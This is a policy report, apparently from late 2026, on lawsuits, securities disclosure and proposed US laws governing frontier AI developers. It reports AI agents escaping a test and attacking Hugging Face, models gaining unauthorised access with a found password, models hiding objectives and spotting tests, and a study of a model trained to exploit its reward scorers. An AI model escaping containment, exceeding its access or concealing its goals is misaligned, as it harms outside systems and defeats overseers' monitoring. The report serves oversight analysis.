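The eight suits of 14 October are separate but coordinated. The states share lawyers, and large parts of their complaints are identical, according to *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026). The states mainly allege that OpenAI called its products safe without good grounds. They cite cases in which ChatGPT allegedly encouraged suicide or violence, gave dangerous medical advice or reinforced delusions. They also argue that OpenAI made the chatbot flattering and gave it humanlike emotion to keep people using it, and that it collected children's data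 without proper consent.

Much of the states' litigation against OpenAI concerns a consumer product more than frontier AI, but the states also cite OpenAI's admissions about the Hugging Face attack, and Iowa makes a separate claim about the testing of autonomous agents. Some states want to restrict self-improving models unless OpenAI can show that the models are aligned with human values (Xinhua, *8 U.S. states sue OpenAI over alleged ChatGPT safety risks*, 2026). Arkansas wants a pause on testing advanced models (Stan, *Arkansas sues OpenAI, alleging it misled users about ChatGPT safety*, 2026).

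As evidence of deception, the states cite warnings from whistleblowers and other internal critics, which could show that OpenAI knew of dangers while it was reassuring parents. They also cite an unfulfilled pledge of computing power for safety research, probably the one from 2023. Their argument that OpenAI's nonprofit status was part of a façade is weaker, because the nonprofit still controls the company under the terms that Delaware and California accepted in 2025.

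OpenAI replied that it had built "industry-leading age-specific protections", including parental controls and reminders to take a break. It said it would work with states on policies for the whole industry, "not just one company", according to *Eight States Sue OpenAI, Alleging ChatGPT Harms Teens* (2026) in the newsletter Platformer. The protections for teenagers address only part of the case, because the states also allege that OpenAI misled adults and tested agents unsafely.

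Seven of the eight attorneys general are Republicans, so these suits do not follow a simple party divide over AI regulation. President Trump has tried to stop states from passing AI laws, but he has also said that the government can use existing laws against AI companies for any harm they cause. The states rely on general laws that apply to every seller, and these are much harder to attack as a patchwork of AI rules. A similar approach recently won $942 million from Meta, although 42 attorneys general took part in the litigation against Meta in 2023.

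Texas went furthest in its demands. Attorney General Ken Paxton wants OpenAI to get a court-appointed expert's approval for new models, Smalley (2026) reports in *Texas sues OpenAI for deceiving consumers about safety*. That would amount to licensing for one company, with the expert in place of a regulator. A court would need strong reasons to impose this in a case about misleading statements, since it could instead order OpenAI to stop making them. Paxton was in a close Senate race when he sued, which may help explain the breadth of his demands but doesn't affect whether the allegations are true.

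### California's case over unsafe testing

California Attorney General Rob Bonta's case is narrower and closer to the concerns of this field, because it concerns how OpenAI tests its most capable models. His *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief* alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in secure environments. These claims can be checked, and Bonta argues they were misleading because OpenAI removed safeguards for its experiments, broke its own internal policies and missed signs that agents had already escaped.

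Bonta rejects the claim that a "rogue" AI caused the attack on Hugging Face. He says the attack was entirely foreseeable because OpenAI knew the models were dangerous and the test environment was flawed. This matters legally because it places responsibility on the company's decisions. To support his argument, he says OpenAI itself has warned about AI-powered cyberattacks for nearly a decade.

He says OpenAI admitted to his office that it had lost control of agents more than 80 times during testing. It had publicly disclosed only 27 such incidents, according to Xinhua's account of the complaint. The difference alone does not prove deception. Some incidents may have been trivial, and leaving something out normally breaks consumer law only if it makes the company's other statements misleading. The state would have a better argument if OpenAI had presented the 27 as a complete list.

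Bonta also accuses OpenAI of obstructing his investigation. He says the company answered subpoenas with public information, blog posts and redacted copies of a few dozen messages. OpenAI's spokesman, Drew Pusateri, said the company had engaged constructively with Bonta's office, according to *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026). Pusateri pointed to the technical and independent reports OpenAI had published and the safeguards it had strengthened since July.

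He also objected that the suit singles out OpenAI for a problem that every major developer has found. Anthropic and Meta did disclose similar escapes, but a company cannot defend a misleading statement by pointing to its competitors' accidents. The objection is a better argument against remedies that would slow only OpenAI. The California Department of Justice has said it is also monitoring the rest of the industry.

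The possible penalty depends on how a court counts violations. If it counted 80 incidents against each of the two defendants, the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC, the maximum would be

80 × 2 × $2,500 = $400,000.

But deception cases usually concern statements. In a 1973 case about encyclopedia sales, California's Supreme Court counted violations by the number of people who had received the misleading claims. If a court did the same here and found that a million people had received OpenAI's assurances, the maximum would be

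1,000,000 × 2 × $2,500 = $5 billion.

The second figure is a maximum, and a judge can set a much lower amount. The public-nuisance claim may matter more for safety. It concerns danger to the public, whether or not anyone relied on a statement, and could lead to an order on how OpenAI contains and monitors its agents. In late November, Bonta was still arguing that OpenAI had "put growth and speed ahead of safety", according to The News International's *California Attorney General gives details of lawsuit against OpenAI* (2026).

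### The charge that developers exaggerate danger

Other critics accuse developers of exaggerating the dangers of AI. The computer scientist Andrew Ng argued in 2023 that some large companies were spreading fear of human extinction to obtain rules that would hurt open-source competitors. In October 2025 Trump's adviser David Sacks accused Anthropic of "a sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering". The Milwaukee Sun reports that Trump has repeatedly called fears about AI a hoax.

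These critics base much of their argument on the companies' motives. A warning that a model is dangerously good at hacking also advertises its ability, and strict rules cost an established company less than a new one. The critics can also cite past warnings that look excessive. In February 2019 OpenAI withheld the full version of GPT-2, a text generator, for fear of misuse, then released it that November, saying it had seen no strong evidence of misuse so far. The delay may have been needless, but it may also have given others time to prepare.

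Anthropic's Dario Amodei replied to Sacks that start-ups are among the company's most important customers, so it would gain nothing by harming them. He also pointed out that SB 53, which Anthropic supported, exempts smaller companies from its main duties. These points are a good answer to the claim that the law protects Anthropic from start-ups, but not to the claim that frightening announcements help sell Claude. The developers have also not behaved like a group seeking regulation, since OpenAI opposed California's SB 1047.

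The charge weakened as it applies to hacking in 2026, when OpenAI's agents broke into other organisations' systems. The company had little to gain commercially from admitting it. Those incidents provide much less evidence about whether AI might cause human extinction. A developer could therefore be right about present dangers, overstate distant ones and still mislead customers about its own safeguards.

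The law gives companies more room to exaggerate to legislators than to customers. The First Amendment broadly protects lobbying, even when it is self-interested, and most predictions of catastrophe are opinions or forecasts. A company that falsely claimed its model had a dangerous ability in order to sell it would not have this protection, because the claim would be false advertising about performance, much like the claims in the FTC's 2024 cases.

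Developers' warnings can now also be used against them in court. Texas quotes an old remark by Altman that AI will "most likely lead to the end of the world" near the top of its complaint. California uses OpenAI's warnings about cyberattacks to argue that the company knew the risks of its experiments. A company that expected such lawsuits would have less reason to publish warnings, whether exaggerated or honest.

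## Share sales and what securities law makes developers disclose

A company that sells shares to the American public must tell investors about its main risks, even if plaintiffs could later quote those warnings against it. Anthropic disclosed its risks in a registration statement filed with the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) on 26 October 2026, and its shares began trading on the Nasdaq less than four weeks later. The SEC can demand fuller or more accurate disclosure, but it cannot block a share sale on the grounds that a company's models are dangerous.

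### The offering

Anthropic (2026) announced on 1 June that it had sent the SEC a confidential draft registration statement. Companies may do this to answer SEC staff's questions before competitors and the public see the document. OpenAI had also filed confidentially by then, according to Parekh (2026) in *AI*, but it has put off its listing until at least 2027, and its draft remains private.

Anthropic's October filing gave results only up to June. Rijo (2026) reports in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute* that an amendment on 2 November added third-quarter results. Subtracting the second-quarter figures from the half-year totals gives the first-quarter figures.

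| 2026 | Revenue | Growth on previous quarter | Operating result |
|---|---|---|---|
| First quarter | $4.7bn | – | –$1.7bn |
| Second quarter | $11.6bn | 144% | +$1.0bn |
| Third quarter | $17.0bn | 47% | –$0.6bn |

Anthropic attributed the third-quarter loss mainly to $5 billion of computing rented at short notice, which costs much more than capacity under long contracts, and to a $2 billion non-cash charge for matching donations. Its net loss for the first half of the year was far larger, at $80.7 billion. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, explains that this loss came from notes that convert into shares. As the shares gained value, Anthropic had to record a larger obligation to the noteholders, but its cash flow in those months was positive.

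The $895 billion of spending commitments in the amendment equals about 13 years of revenue at the third-quarter rate. The part owed to Google's cloud business rose from $114.5 billion to $121.3 billion in the week between the two filings.

The SEC declared the registration statement effective on 18 November, and Anthropic priced 980 million shares at $83 each, above its planned range (Anthropic, 2026). The sale raised $81.3 billion, beating the $75 billion record SpaceX had set in June, according to CBS News' *Anthropic shares jump in Nasdaq trading debut after record IPO* (2026). Existing shareholders sold only 2.4% of the shares, so nearly all the money went to the company. Constantin (2026) reported in *Anthropic shares jump 34% at open in record Nasdaq debut* that the first trade the next day was at $111.50, which briefly valued Anthropic at more than $2 trillion. Anthropic (2026) announced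 on 20 November that the banks had also used their option to buy another 147 million shares. This brought the sale to about $93.5 billion, excluding a separate private placement.

### What investors must be told, and who checks it

A prospectus must cover the material facts about a company. The Supreme Court has defined a fact as material if there is a substantial likelihood that a reasonable investor would consider it important. For an event that may never happen, the court weighs its probability against its size. Suppose there were a 2% chance of an incident that halved the value of a company worth $1.3 trillion. The expected loss would be

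0.02 × 0.5 × $1.3 trillion = $13 billion,

which few investors would ignore. Under this test, even an unlikely catastrophe can belong in a prospectus.

But the test measures harm to investors. If a model caused $5 trillion of damage to other people, Anthropic's shareholders could lose no more than their shares were worth, and the test would not count the rest. Human extinction fits the test even less well. It would wipe out every investment, so the risk gives an investor little reason to prefer another company's shares to Anthropic's.

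SEC staff read the draft and send the company written comments, which might ask it to explain a figure or replace a vague warning with a specific one. They normally publish this correspondence no sooner than 20 business days after a registration statement takes effect, which for Anthropic means mid-December at the earliest. The SEC can refuse or suspend a statement that is incomplete or misleading, but not one that is complete and accurate, even if the company's business plan is reckless.

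Congress chose disclosure in the Securities Act of 1933, leaving investors to decide what to buy. Some states went further and judged the merits of an offering. In 1980 Massachusetts regulators barred residents from buying shares in Apple's initial public offering because they considered the shares too risky. Those residents missed one of the most profitable investments in history, which illustrates the danger of having officials pick investments. In 1996 Congress barred states from reviewing the merits of shares listed on the main national exchanges.

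The SEC does not have the testers or the access to the model that it would need to judge whether a frontier model is safe. The cover of Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026) carries the standard notice that the SEC has neither approved the shares nor judged whether the prospectus is accurate, and that claiming otherwise is a crime. Anthropic therefore cannot advertise the SEC's review as a sign that Claude is safe.

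Auditors check only the annual accounts. They read the rest of the document for conflicts with those accounts, but they don't test whether a safeguard works. They also had not audited Anthropic's 2026 results, because the law allows unaudited figures for part of a year. About $33 billion of the roughly $38 billion in revenue that Anthropic reported for January 2025 to September 2026 was unaudited.

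### The risks in Anthropic's prospectus

*Anthropic's IPO outlines AI's extraordinary risks* (Mills, 2026) reports that the risk factors in Anthropic's IPO filing run to 69,800 words, compared with 15,600 in Meta's filing before it went public. Anthropic tells investors that advanced AI could pose "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity", particularly if people misuse it or let it act with great autonomy. ABC News' *Anthropic's SEC filing devotes 90 pages to risk* (2026) reports that Anthropic's most capable models can already give meaningful help to someone trying to build chemical or biological weapons, and that the company concedes its safeguards are incomplete.

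Other passages concern Anthropic's control of its own models:

- **Oversight:** its models have become better at getting around some safety techniques, including by hiding their objectives, so its ability to measure their alignment may decline.
- **Internal use:** Claude writes a large and growing share of Anthropic's code and does more and more of its safety research, which a misaligned model could undermine.
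- **Incidents:** four models gained unauthorised access to outside systems during hacking tests. One used a password it had found to become an administrator, changed settings and reached a person's private information.
- **Insurance:** the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

The November amendment added that Anthropic may "imminently" meet its safety framework's definition of "dramatically accelerated progress attributable to AI", which would trigger extra safety measures. The filing gave the public specific, current information about a frontier developer's capabilities because investors might care about it.

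*Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include possible harms from runaway AI* (Ortutay, 2026) reports Anthropic's warning that a serious incident at any frontier developer, including a competitor, could bring sweeping new rules. The dispute with the Pentagon could do "significant reputational harm" however the courts rule, and customers might delay purchases or demand extra protection in their contracts. *Anthropic’s S-1 risk factors include human extinction* (Nolan, 2026) also lists possible nationalisation among the political risks.

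Mowshowitz, who writes a widely read newsletter on AI, finds the document too mild. He objects that Anthropic mentions existential risk only briefly and in the passive voice. The central sentence begins "Concerns have been raised", and Anthropic does not say there whether it shares them or how likely it thinks a catastrophe is. Its chief executive, Dario Amodei, has publicly put the chance that AI destroys humanity at 10% to 25%. Mowshowitz also notes that Anthropic commits to hosting outside evaluators but makes the rest of Amodei's plan for slowing AI development conditional on the whole industry joining.

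Some critics accused the company of hiding its slower third-quarter growth by leaving those results out of the October filing. Mowshowitz rejects this because 26 days was too short to prepare the results to the required standard, and the company supplied them in an amendment a week later.

### Who controls the listed company

As a public benefit corporation, Anthropic must balance shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people its conduct materially affects, and its stated purpose of developing advanced AI responsibly for humanity's long-term benefit. Delaware law gives directors wide discretion over how they do this. Only shareholders can sue to enforce this duty, so a person harmed by a model can't do so unless they hold shares. In a listed company, shareholders who sue need 2% of the shares or $2 million worth, whichever is less.

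Two special classes of stock, neither with any claim on profits, decide most votes:

- **The trust:** the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees are meant to have no financial stake in Anthropic, generally elects and can remove a majority of the directors. Its appointees became a majority in April 2026, according to Kingston, a professor of business ethics.
- **The founders:** a company owned by the seven co-founders has 50.1% of the votes on matters put to shareholders generally, including the election of the other directors.

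People who bought shares in November therefore cannot outvote the founders, even if they all vote together. Mowshowitz reads the filing as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the trust. He considers the trust a good governance body but not one focused on AI safety. The structure protects Anthropic from shareholders who want faster releases, but it would also protect the founders from those who want more caution.

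### Liability for false statements

Section 11 of the Securities Act lets investors sue over a material misstatement or omission in a registration statement without proving that the company meant to deceive them. Directors, underwriting banks and auditors can also be liable unless they show that they investigated with reasonable care. The banks therefore had their own reason to question Anthropic's account of its safety.

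The sums can be very large. If Anthropic's shares fell to $50 because investors learned that it had misdescribed its safeguards, the damages could reach $33 a share:

$33 × 1.127 billion shares ≈ $37 billion.

This is an upper limit because Anthropic could avoid paying for any part of the fall that had another cause, and because investors must trace their shares to the registered offering, which becomes hard once employees and early backers start selling their own. Even a small fraction of that amount would far exceed the $1 million maximum penalty for a violation of California's SB 53.

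A warning can be misleading if it describes something that has already happened as only a possibility. In 2021 a federal appeals court let shareholders sue Google's parent, Alphabet, over such a disclosure. Alphabet had discovered a flaw that exposed users' data, then reported no material change in its risks. It later settled for $350 million. Such liability may explain why Anthropic wrote that its safeguards "have been and may in the future again be circumvented".

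The same liability encourages companies to list every danger they can think of, because an investor who was clearly warned will struggle to claim deception. A 69,800-word filing may protect Anthropic more than it informs small investors. Disclosing a danger also does not oblige a company to act on it. If Anthropic accurately described a dangerous model and then released it, it would still have met its duty to investors.

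Listed companies also have continuing duties. Anthropic must publish regular financial reports and audited annual accounts. False statements made after the offering can lead to fraud claims, although investors must show intent or recklessness. An SEC rule adopted in 2023 requires companies to report a cybersecurity incident within four business days of deciding that it is material. A theft of Claude's weights would probably have to be reported, but an attack by Claude on another organization's systems might not, because the rule covers breaches of the company's own systems.

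### Calls to delay or block the sale

In mid-October New York City's comptroller, Mark Levine, asked Amodei to pause the offering until Anthropic had resolved concerns about its governance, safety and pace of development, according to Law360's *NYC Comptroller Urges Anthropic To Ease Risks Before IPO*. Levine, who oversees public pension funds with $330 billion in assets, argued that a catastrophic incident after the listing could sharply lower the share price, as 金融界's *纽约市主计长莱文致信Anthropic首席执行官* (2026) reports. The city's exposure to Anthropic was then under $10 million, according to 华尔街见闻's *报道：纽约市主计长敦促Anthropic暂停推进IPO*, which cites CNBC. Levine was therefore concerned mainly with shares the funds might buy later, since many pension funds track share indexes.

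Levine had no power to stop the sale. Anthropic contacted him after the letter, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic reaches out to NYC Comptroller ahead of its IPO* (2026). That week the company also announced that METR, the outside evaluator, would get the same access as an employee to assess its models' risks. This partly addressed his safety concerns but did not affect shareholders' votes. Al Bayan's *المراقب المالي لنيويورك يحذر من إضعاف حقوق المساهمين في طرح «أنثروبيك»* (2026) reported his second warning, issued on 2 November, about weakened shareholder rights.

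The same day, Scherer (2026) made a financial case against the offering in *The SEC Should Block Anthropic’s IPO to Protect the Public*. He counts at least $582 billion in payments that Anthropic has promised to five suppliers and cannot cancel, against $96 billion in cash. These commitments are not on the balance sheet, but he considers them debts in practice. He doubts that businesses will pay enough for AI to cover them, and expects workers and retirees to bear the losses if they don't.

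Scherer says that revenue growth slowed to a crawl over the summer. That could be true even though revenue rose 47% in one quarter, because the quarterly totals would look much the same if revenue had climbed steeply until June and then stayed almost flat. His worry about the commitments is also reasonable. However, he found the figures in Anthropic's own filing, which makes it harder to argue that the company concealed them. The SEC also cannot refuse the shares on the grounds that they are a bad investment.

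On 18 November, the day before trading began, the Center for AI Safety and a group of public figures published *The MisAnthropic Statement*. They wrote that "Anthropic is not a safe AI company" and accused it of racing to build self-improving AI that it says could escape human control. They also accused it of using its reputation for safety to court investors while it "quietly weakened its safety pledges" and lobbied for rules in its own interest. By 24 November more than 1,000 people had signed, according to Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026), in *AISN #86*. The signatories included the computer scientist Judea Pearl, the economist Oliver Hart and the legal scholar Laurence Tribe, but also Guillaume Verdon, a leading advocate of faster AI development.

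Anthropic's own documents support the first charge. Mowshowitz reports that the company's business plan centers on using AI to improve AI, and that it tells investors it will lose to competitors otherwise. The word "quietly" is less fair to the best-known change, the end of Anthropic's unilateral commitment to pause, because its chief science officer explained that change to Time magazine. The statement also does not define a safe AI company, so readers cannot tell whether any frontier developer would qualify as one.

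Anthropic responds to such criticism in general terms in its prospectus, where the founders write that they started the company largely to help the world gain AI's benefits "and avoid its dangers". In a video for investors, Amodei said the company had to manage the risks carefully while running a viable business, according to Inquisitr's *Anthropic prices IPO at $83 a share, above planned range* (2026). Neither statement explains what Anthropic would do if caution and viability conflicted.

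### Does a listing make a developer more careful?

Brian Mulberry, a strategist at Zacks Investment Research, praised the transparency that US markets require of companies raising money from the public. Anthropic's filing supports his view, because it describes the company's finances, its control structure and the ways its models could ruin the business, and OpenAI has published no comparable account. Short sellers, who profit when a share price falls, also now have a reason to look for false claims by Anthropic, and unlike a regulator, they don't need a mandate from Congress.

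Mills describes the opposite danger, that investors will press Anthropic to build better models than its competitors, in conflict with its safety commitments. Shareholders can exert this pressure without votes. Anthropic pays employees partly in shares, so a falling share price makes it harder to keep them, and it also makes new capital more expensive. If Anthropic held back a finished model for three months, it might have to disclose the delay, and its share price could drop within minutes.

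But much of that pressure existed before the listing. Anthropic had signed most of its computing contracts as a private company, and it needs revenue from new models to pay for them whoever owns its shares. OpenAI faces similar competition without a listing. Public ownership may even make it easier to delay a release. Anthropic disclosed on the cover of its prospectus that directors must weigh humanity's long-term benefit against shareholders' returns, so an investor who lost money on a delay would find it hard to claim surprise.

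By early December the shares had traded for just over two weeks, too short a time to show any effect on when Anthropic releases models. Anthropic is already disclosing more, but the extra pressure from investors is still a prediction. More disclosure may not offset that pressure, since investors who learn that a model is dangerous may still want Anthropic to sell it.

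## Proposals for audits, licensing and a federal regulator

No US law requires anyone outside a frontier AI developer to check its safety. Several bills in Congress would change that. Some would make developers hire independent auditors or let officials shut a model down, and one would require government approval before release. None had become law by early December 2026. Some audits may start before any of these bills passes, because the White House's Super Intelligence Force has given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors, according to *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026).

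### What an auditor would examine

The agents that attacked Hugging Face escaped from an internal test, so an auditor who looked only at released models would have missed the problem.

| Subject | Question | Access needed |
|---|---|---|
| Models | What dangerous things can the model do, and do its safeguards hold? | The model with and without safeguards, its reasoning, and ideally its weights and training data |
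| Internal use | What can agents reach inside the company, and would staff notice an escape? | Activity logs, monitoring systems and interviews with staff |
| Security | Could a thief or a dishonest employee take the weights? | Access records, and permission to attempt a break-in |
| Safety claims | Do public statements match what the company knew? | Unredacted test results and internal messages |

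An experiment at Anthropic suggests that auditors are more likely to find a model's hidden goals if they have its weights and training data. In *Auditing Language Models for Hidden Objectives*, Marks and colleagues (2025) trained a model to pursue a concealed goal of exploiting errors in the automated systems that score a model's answers during training. They asked four teams to work out what was wrong with it. Three teams had the weights and the training data, and all three found the goal. The fourth could only send the model questions, as a customer can, and failed. Four teams are a small sample, and a goal that developers didn't train in deliberately might be harder to find.

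Evaluators have usually had less access than audit proposals call for. In August 2025 METR concluded that OpenAI's GPT-5 was unlikely to cause a catastrophe by acting autonomously. METR could read the model's reasoning and measure the length of software tasks it could complete. But METR's conclusion also depended on OpenAI's answers to a list of questions, and METR could not check those answers itself. OpenAI's legal and communications staff also had to approve the report before publication.

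In February 2026, Apollo Research, which tests models for deception, declined to give a formal assessment of Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6 because the model's outputs so often mentioned that it was probably in a test. A model that behaves well only when it detects a test will also pass an auditor's tests, so an auditor would need to see records of how the model behaves in ordinary work.

The outside investigators who spent six days at OpenAI after the Hugging Face attack had such records. But they were reconstructing one incident, which is a narrower job than judging whether a company's safety practices meet a standard.

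Audits can differ greatly in depth, so *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage et al., 2026) proposes four levels of assurance. The lowest resembles today's short evaluations with limited access. At the highest, an auditor could expect to catch a developer that was trying to deceive it. Without such a scale, a company that hires an auditor by 31 December could announce that it had passed an audit, and customers would not know whether the auditor had spent a week or a year there.

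### Who pays, and how independence fails

Companies normally choose and pay their own auditors, which gives auditors a reason to please them. In 2000 the energy company Enron paid the accounting firm Arthur Andersen $25 million for its audit and $27 million for other work. Enron collapsed the next year after hiding large debts. The problem could be worse in AI because there are only a few large developers, so an evaluator that offends one may lose much of its income.

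There is good evidence that changing who pays auditors can help. In the Indian state of Gujarat, factories used to choose and pay the firms that measured their pollution. For *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors* (2013), Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues assigned auditors to some factories at random, paid them from a common fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the legal limit, and the factories cut their pollution. The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show how much of the improvement came from changing who paid. Pollution is also much easier to measure than the risk from an AI model.

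Giving auditors access also carries risks. Patrick Hedger of NetChoice, a technology industry group, objected that an earlier House proposal's "aggressive auditing regime" could expose trade secrets and private records, according to the Washington Examiner's *The pitfalls facing the bipartisan AI regulation bill*. Brendan Steinhauser of the Alliance for Secure AI Action replied that having no independent verifiers was riskier. A developer can reduce the risk of leaks by making auditors work in its offices on its computers, but if it also forbids them to take notes, they will struggle to support their conclusions later.

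### The FRONTIER Act

Jay Obernolte introduced the *FRONTIER Act* in the U.S. House of Representatives on 23 July 2026 with five cosponsors, including Lori Trahan, with whom he had released a draft bill in June. The act would create an under secretary of commerce for AI security and place developers of models trained with more than 10^26 operations in three tiers.

Every frontier developer would publish a report with each new model and tell Commerce about serious incidents within 72 hours. A "large" developer, with more than $50 million in revenue and at least $1 billion in spending on AI development over three years, would also publish a safety framework and hire an auditor every year to check whether it had followed the framework. A "very large" developer, with more than $5 billion in revenue and at least $10 billion in such spending, would also need an independent verification organisation,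 licensed by Commerce, to examine it.

The spending test brings in companies that train expensive models before they earn much. But a developer has to meet both tests, so one with no product would stay out of the upper tiers however much it spent. The under secretary could raise the thresholds but not lower them, even if better methods made smaller training runs dangerous.

The verifier would have to judge whether the developer's framework and practices are good enough, including for internal use. This is more demanding than auditing compliance, since a compliance auditor can approve a weak framework as long as the company follows it. The verifier would report at least every six months and send each report to Commerce and the developer at the same time, so the developer could not soften it first. The developer would have 14 days to describe its response, and the verifier would have another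 seven to say whether that response was adequate.

The standard for "good enough" is that a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk. Suppose a model would bring benefits worth $100 billion but had a 1% chance of causing $5 trillion of damage. The expected damage would be

0.01 × $5 trillion = $50 billion,

so a verifier could find the risk acceptable. Many people would not, particularly if the benefits went to customers and shareholders while everyone bore the risk. A verifier would also have to estimate both figures, and a small change in the probability could reverse the answer.

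The FRONTIER Act deals with only part of the independence problem. It would bar an annual auditor and a developer from having a financial interest in each other, and the auditor's fee could not depend on the result. Verifiers would have to disclose their funding, and the Government Accountability Office would report every year on whether they were independent of the industry. But developers would still choose and pay both their auditors and their verifiers. A verifier would have a reason to be strict, because it could lose its licence if a model it had approved turned out to be too dangerous, but the bill would also protect it from almost all lawsuits over a catastrophe. That protection might be necessary to attract any verifiers, given that some evaluation agreements now expose Anthropic to unlimited liability.

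The commerce secretary could suspend or restrict a model's development, release or internal use, but only after finding an imminent risk that a single incident would cause more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage. A provisional order could last 45 days and could come without warning if there was no time to give one. A final order would last 90 days and could be renewed, and the secretary would have to publish it with reasons.

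A developer could ask Commerce for a hearing on a provisional order but, except on constitutional grounds, could not challenge it in court until there was a final order. Commerce's controls on Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 lasted 18 days, so under the bill they could have begun and ended without a court reviewing whether they were justified.

The FRONTIER Act would make this procedure the only way for any official, including the president, to restrict a model because of imminent catastrophic risk. It might not prevent another order like June's, because Commerce based that order on the risk of diversion to foreign military intelligence.

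The bill would have handled the Hugging Face attack better than California's SB 53, which did not require a report. *Congress moves at tech pace*, a commentary on the bill, notes that three of the bill's four reporting triggers require no harm. Commerce would therefore have learned of the attack but might have lacked the power to order anything, since the theft of five datasets falls far short of the bill's definition of a catastrophe. In August, Representative Suhas Subramanyam called for adding rules on containing models to the bill and for a committee to take it up in September (Kelley, 2026, *Lawmaker pushes for AI containment language in FRONTIER Act*).

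### The AI Kill Switch Act and its competitors

Ted Lieu, a Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Republican, introduced a shorter bill in the U.S. House of Representatives the same day. The *AI Kill Switch Act* (2026) would require the largest developers to be able to stop a model, cut off particular users and shut the system down. After a serious incident, the Department of Homeland Security could order them to take these steps, once it had consulted the commerce secretary and the director of national intelligence.

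The bill's text is dated 13 July, three days before Hugging Face disclosed the intrusion. The attack can therefore explain the attention the bill received but not why its sponsors wrote it, although The Next Web's *A rogue AI hacked Hugging Face. Now Congress wants a kill switch* presents the bill as a response to the attack. The bill might not cover the attack, because it excludes whatever happens in "red-teaming or other structured testing" and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. The government could answer that the bill defines red-teaming as taking place in a controlled environment, which the agents had left.

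In 2025, U.S. Senators Josh Hawley, a Republican, and Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, proposed a bill that would require developers to submit their systems to an evaluation programme in the Department of Energy. The bill would prohibit anyone from deploying an advanced system without complying.

| | FRONTIER Act, July text | AI Kill Switch Act | Hawley–Blumenthal bill |
|---|---|---|---|
| Scope | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations, with three tiers of developer | Systems that cost over $100m in computing, from companies earning at least $500m a year from them | Models trained with more than 10^26 operations |
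| Main duties | Safety frameworks, audits, and incident reports within 72 hours | Ability to shut a system down, and incident reports within 15 days | Participation in federal evaluations |
| Enforcing body | Commerce Department, with federal and state attorneys general | Homeland Security, through its cybersecurity agency, CISA | Energy Department |
| Civil penalties | Up to $1m per violation per day; $10m for defying an emergency order | Up to $2m a day; $20m for defying an order | At least $1m a day |
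| Court review | Washington district court, after a final order | D.C. Circuit, within 60 days of an order | – |
| Status in early December 2026 | Trahan has published a revised version | Not passed | Not passed |

The Artificial Intelligence Risk Management and Security Act would create a safety board and allow fines of up to $250,000 per violation per day. Anthropic took in about $185 million a day in the third quarter of 2026, so one such fine would be little more than 0.1% of its daily revenue. The Kill Switch Act's maximum fine of $20 million a day would be about 11%, enough to make defying an order unattractive.

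Two stronger proposals appeared in early December. Senator Adam Schiff's MONITOR Act would require approval before a developer could release an advanced model. Representatives Don Beyer, Sara Jacobs and Celeste Maloy published a discussion draft called the SAFE AI Act. Hashim and colleagues write that both proposals, like the revised FRONTIER Act, would create a regulator in the Commerce Department that would have models evaluated and could block dangerous ones.

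None of the three would override stronger state laws. That is a major change from the July text of the FRONTIER Act, which barred states from imposing new duties on developers to disclose catastrophic risks, undergo audits or report incidents. In September, the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation had joined organisations as different as Consumer Reports and the Institute for Family Studies in asking the Senate for a federal minimum that states could exceed (ARI, 2026). They also wanted the government to set the safety standards and make independent audits compulsory.

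The Senate's bipartisan talks have moved more slowly than their participants hoped. *Bipartisan AI safety bill gains momentum on the Hill* (Gold, 2026) reported that a bill could come as early as mid-September. Negotiators were discussing making companies responsible for designing safe products and giving federal courts a role, according to *US Senate negotiators consider requiring AI firms to mitigate known major risks* (Rozen, 2026). Three months later, Hashim and colleagues did not include the Senate bill among the three they considered serious.

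Bills that Congress does not pass by early January 2027 will lapse and have to be reintroduced. Democrats will then control both chambers. Maria Cantwell, who is in line to chair the Senate Commerce Committee, set out six principles for legislation in October, according to the committee's *Cantwell Outlines Comprehensive Governance Framework for Safe and Secure Frontier AI* (2026). The election therefore improved the prospects of a stricter law, but Trump could still veto one.

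### The case for approval before release

Licensing makes most sense for harms that nobody can undo. If a model helps someone release a dangerous virus, punishing the developer in court won't contain it. The developer might also be unable to pay for the damage, since Anthropic has warned investors that the whole insurance industry may be unable to cover a catastrophic AI incident. Requiring approval also puts the burden of proof on the company, which knows the model best, whereas officials with a kill switch have to discover the danger before they can act.

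Another, more practical argument for the MONITOR Act is that it would, as Hashim and colleagues write, in effect formalise the Trump administration's current approach. If developers already wait for officials to be satisfied under an unpublished framework, a statute could give them a known standard, a deadline and a right of appeal.

Requiring approval before release would not have stopped the attack on Hugging Face, because OpenAI was testing its research model internally. To cover such a model, a law would have to license training or internal use. Officials would have to judge experiments before anyone knew the results, which is harder and much more intrusive than approving releases.

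Licensing AI models could raise free-speech objections, because American courts are suspicious of any rule that requires permission to publish. In 1999 a federal appeals panel held that the government could not require a licence to publish encryption source code, though the court later withdrew the opinion. Supporters of licensing can reply that a model does things as well as expressing them, and that officials would be judging whether it can break into computers. In 2000 another appeals court accepted that source code is speech but said the government has more freedom to regulate what code does. The supporters' argument works well for hacking and weapons, but it is much weaker for the risk of a model manipulating people, because officials would have to judge what the model says.

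**Agency capacity.** Nobody knows whether the government could review models quickly and well. WilmerHale expects the new Congress to ask how staff and leadership changes have affected CAISSI, as CAISI is now called, and how budget cuts have weakened CISA, the agency that would operate the kill switch. Fees could pay for more experts. Drug companies have paid fees since 1992 that let the Food and Drug Administration hire more reviewers, and approvals have become faster. But the agency's target for reviewing an ordinary new drug is still ten months, by which time a frontier model may be out of date. The government could also use licensed private verifiers, as in the FRONTIER Act, but without its own experts it would have trouble telling good verifiers from bad ones.

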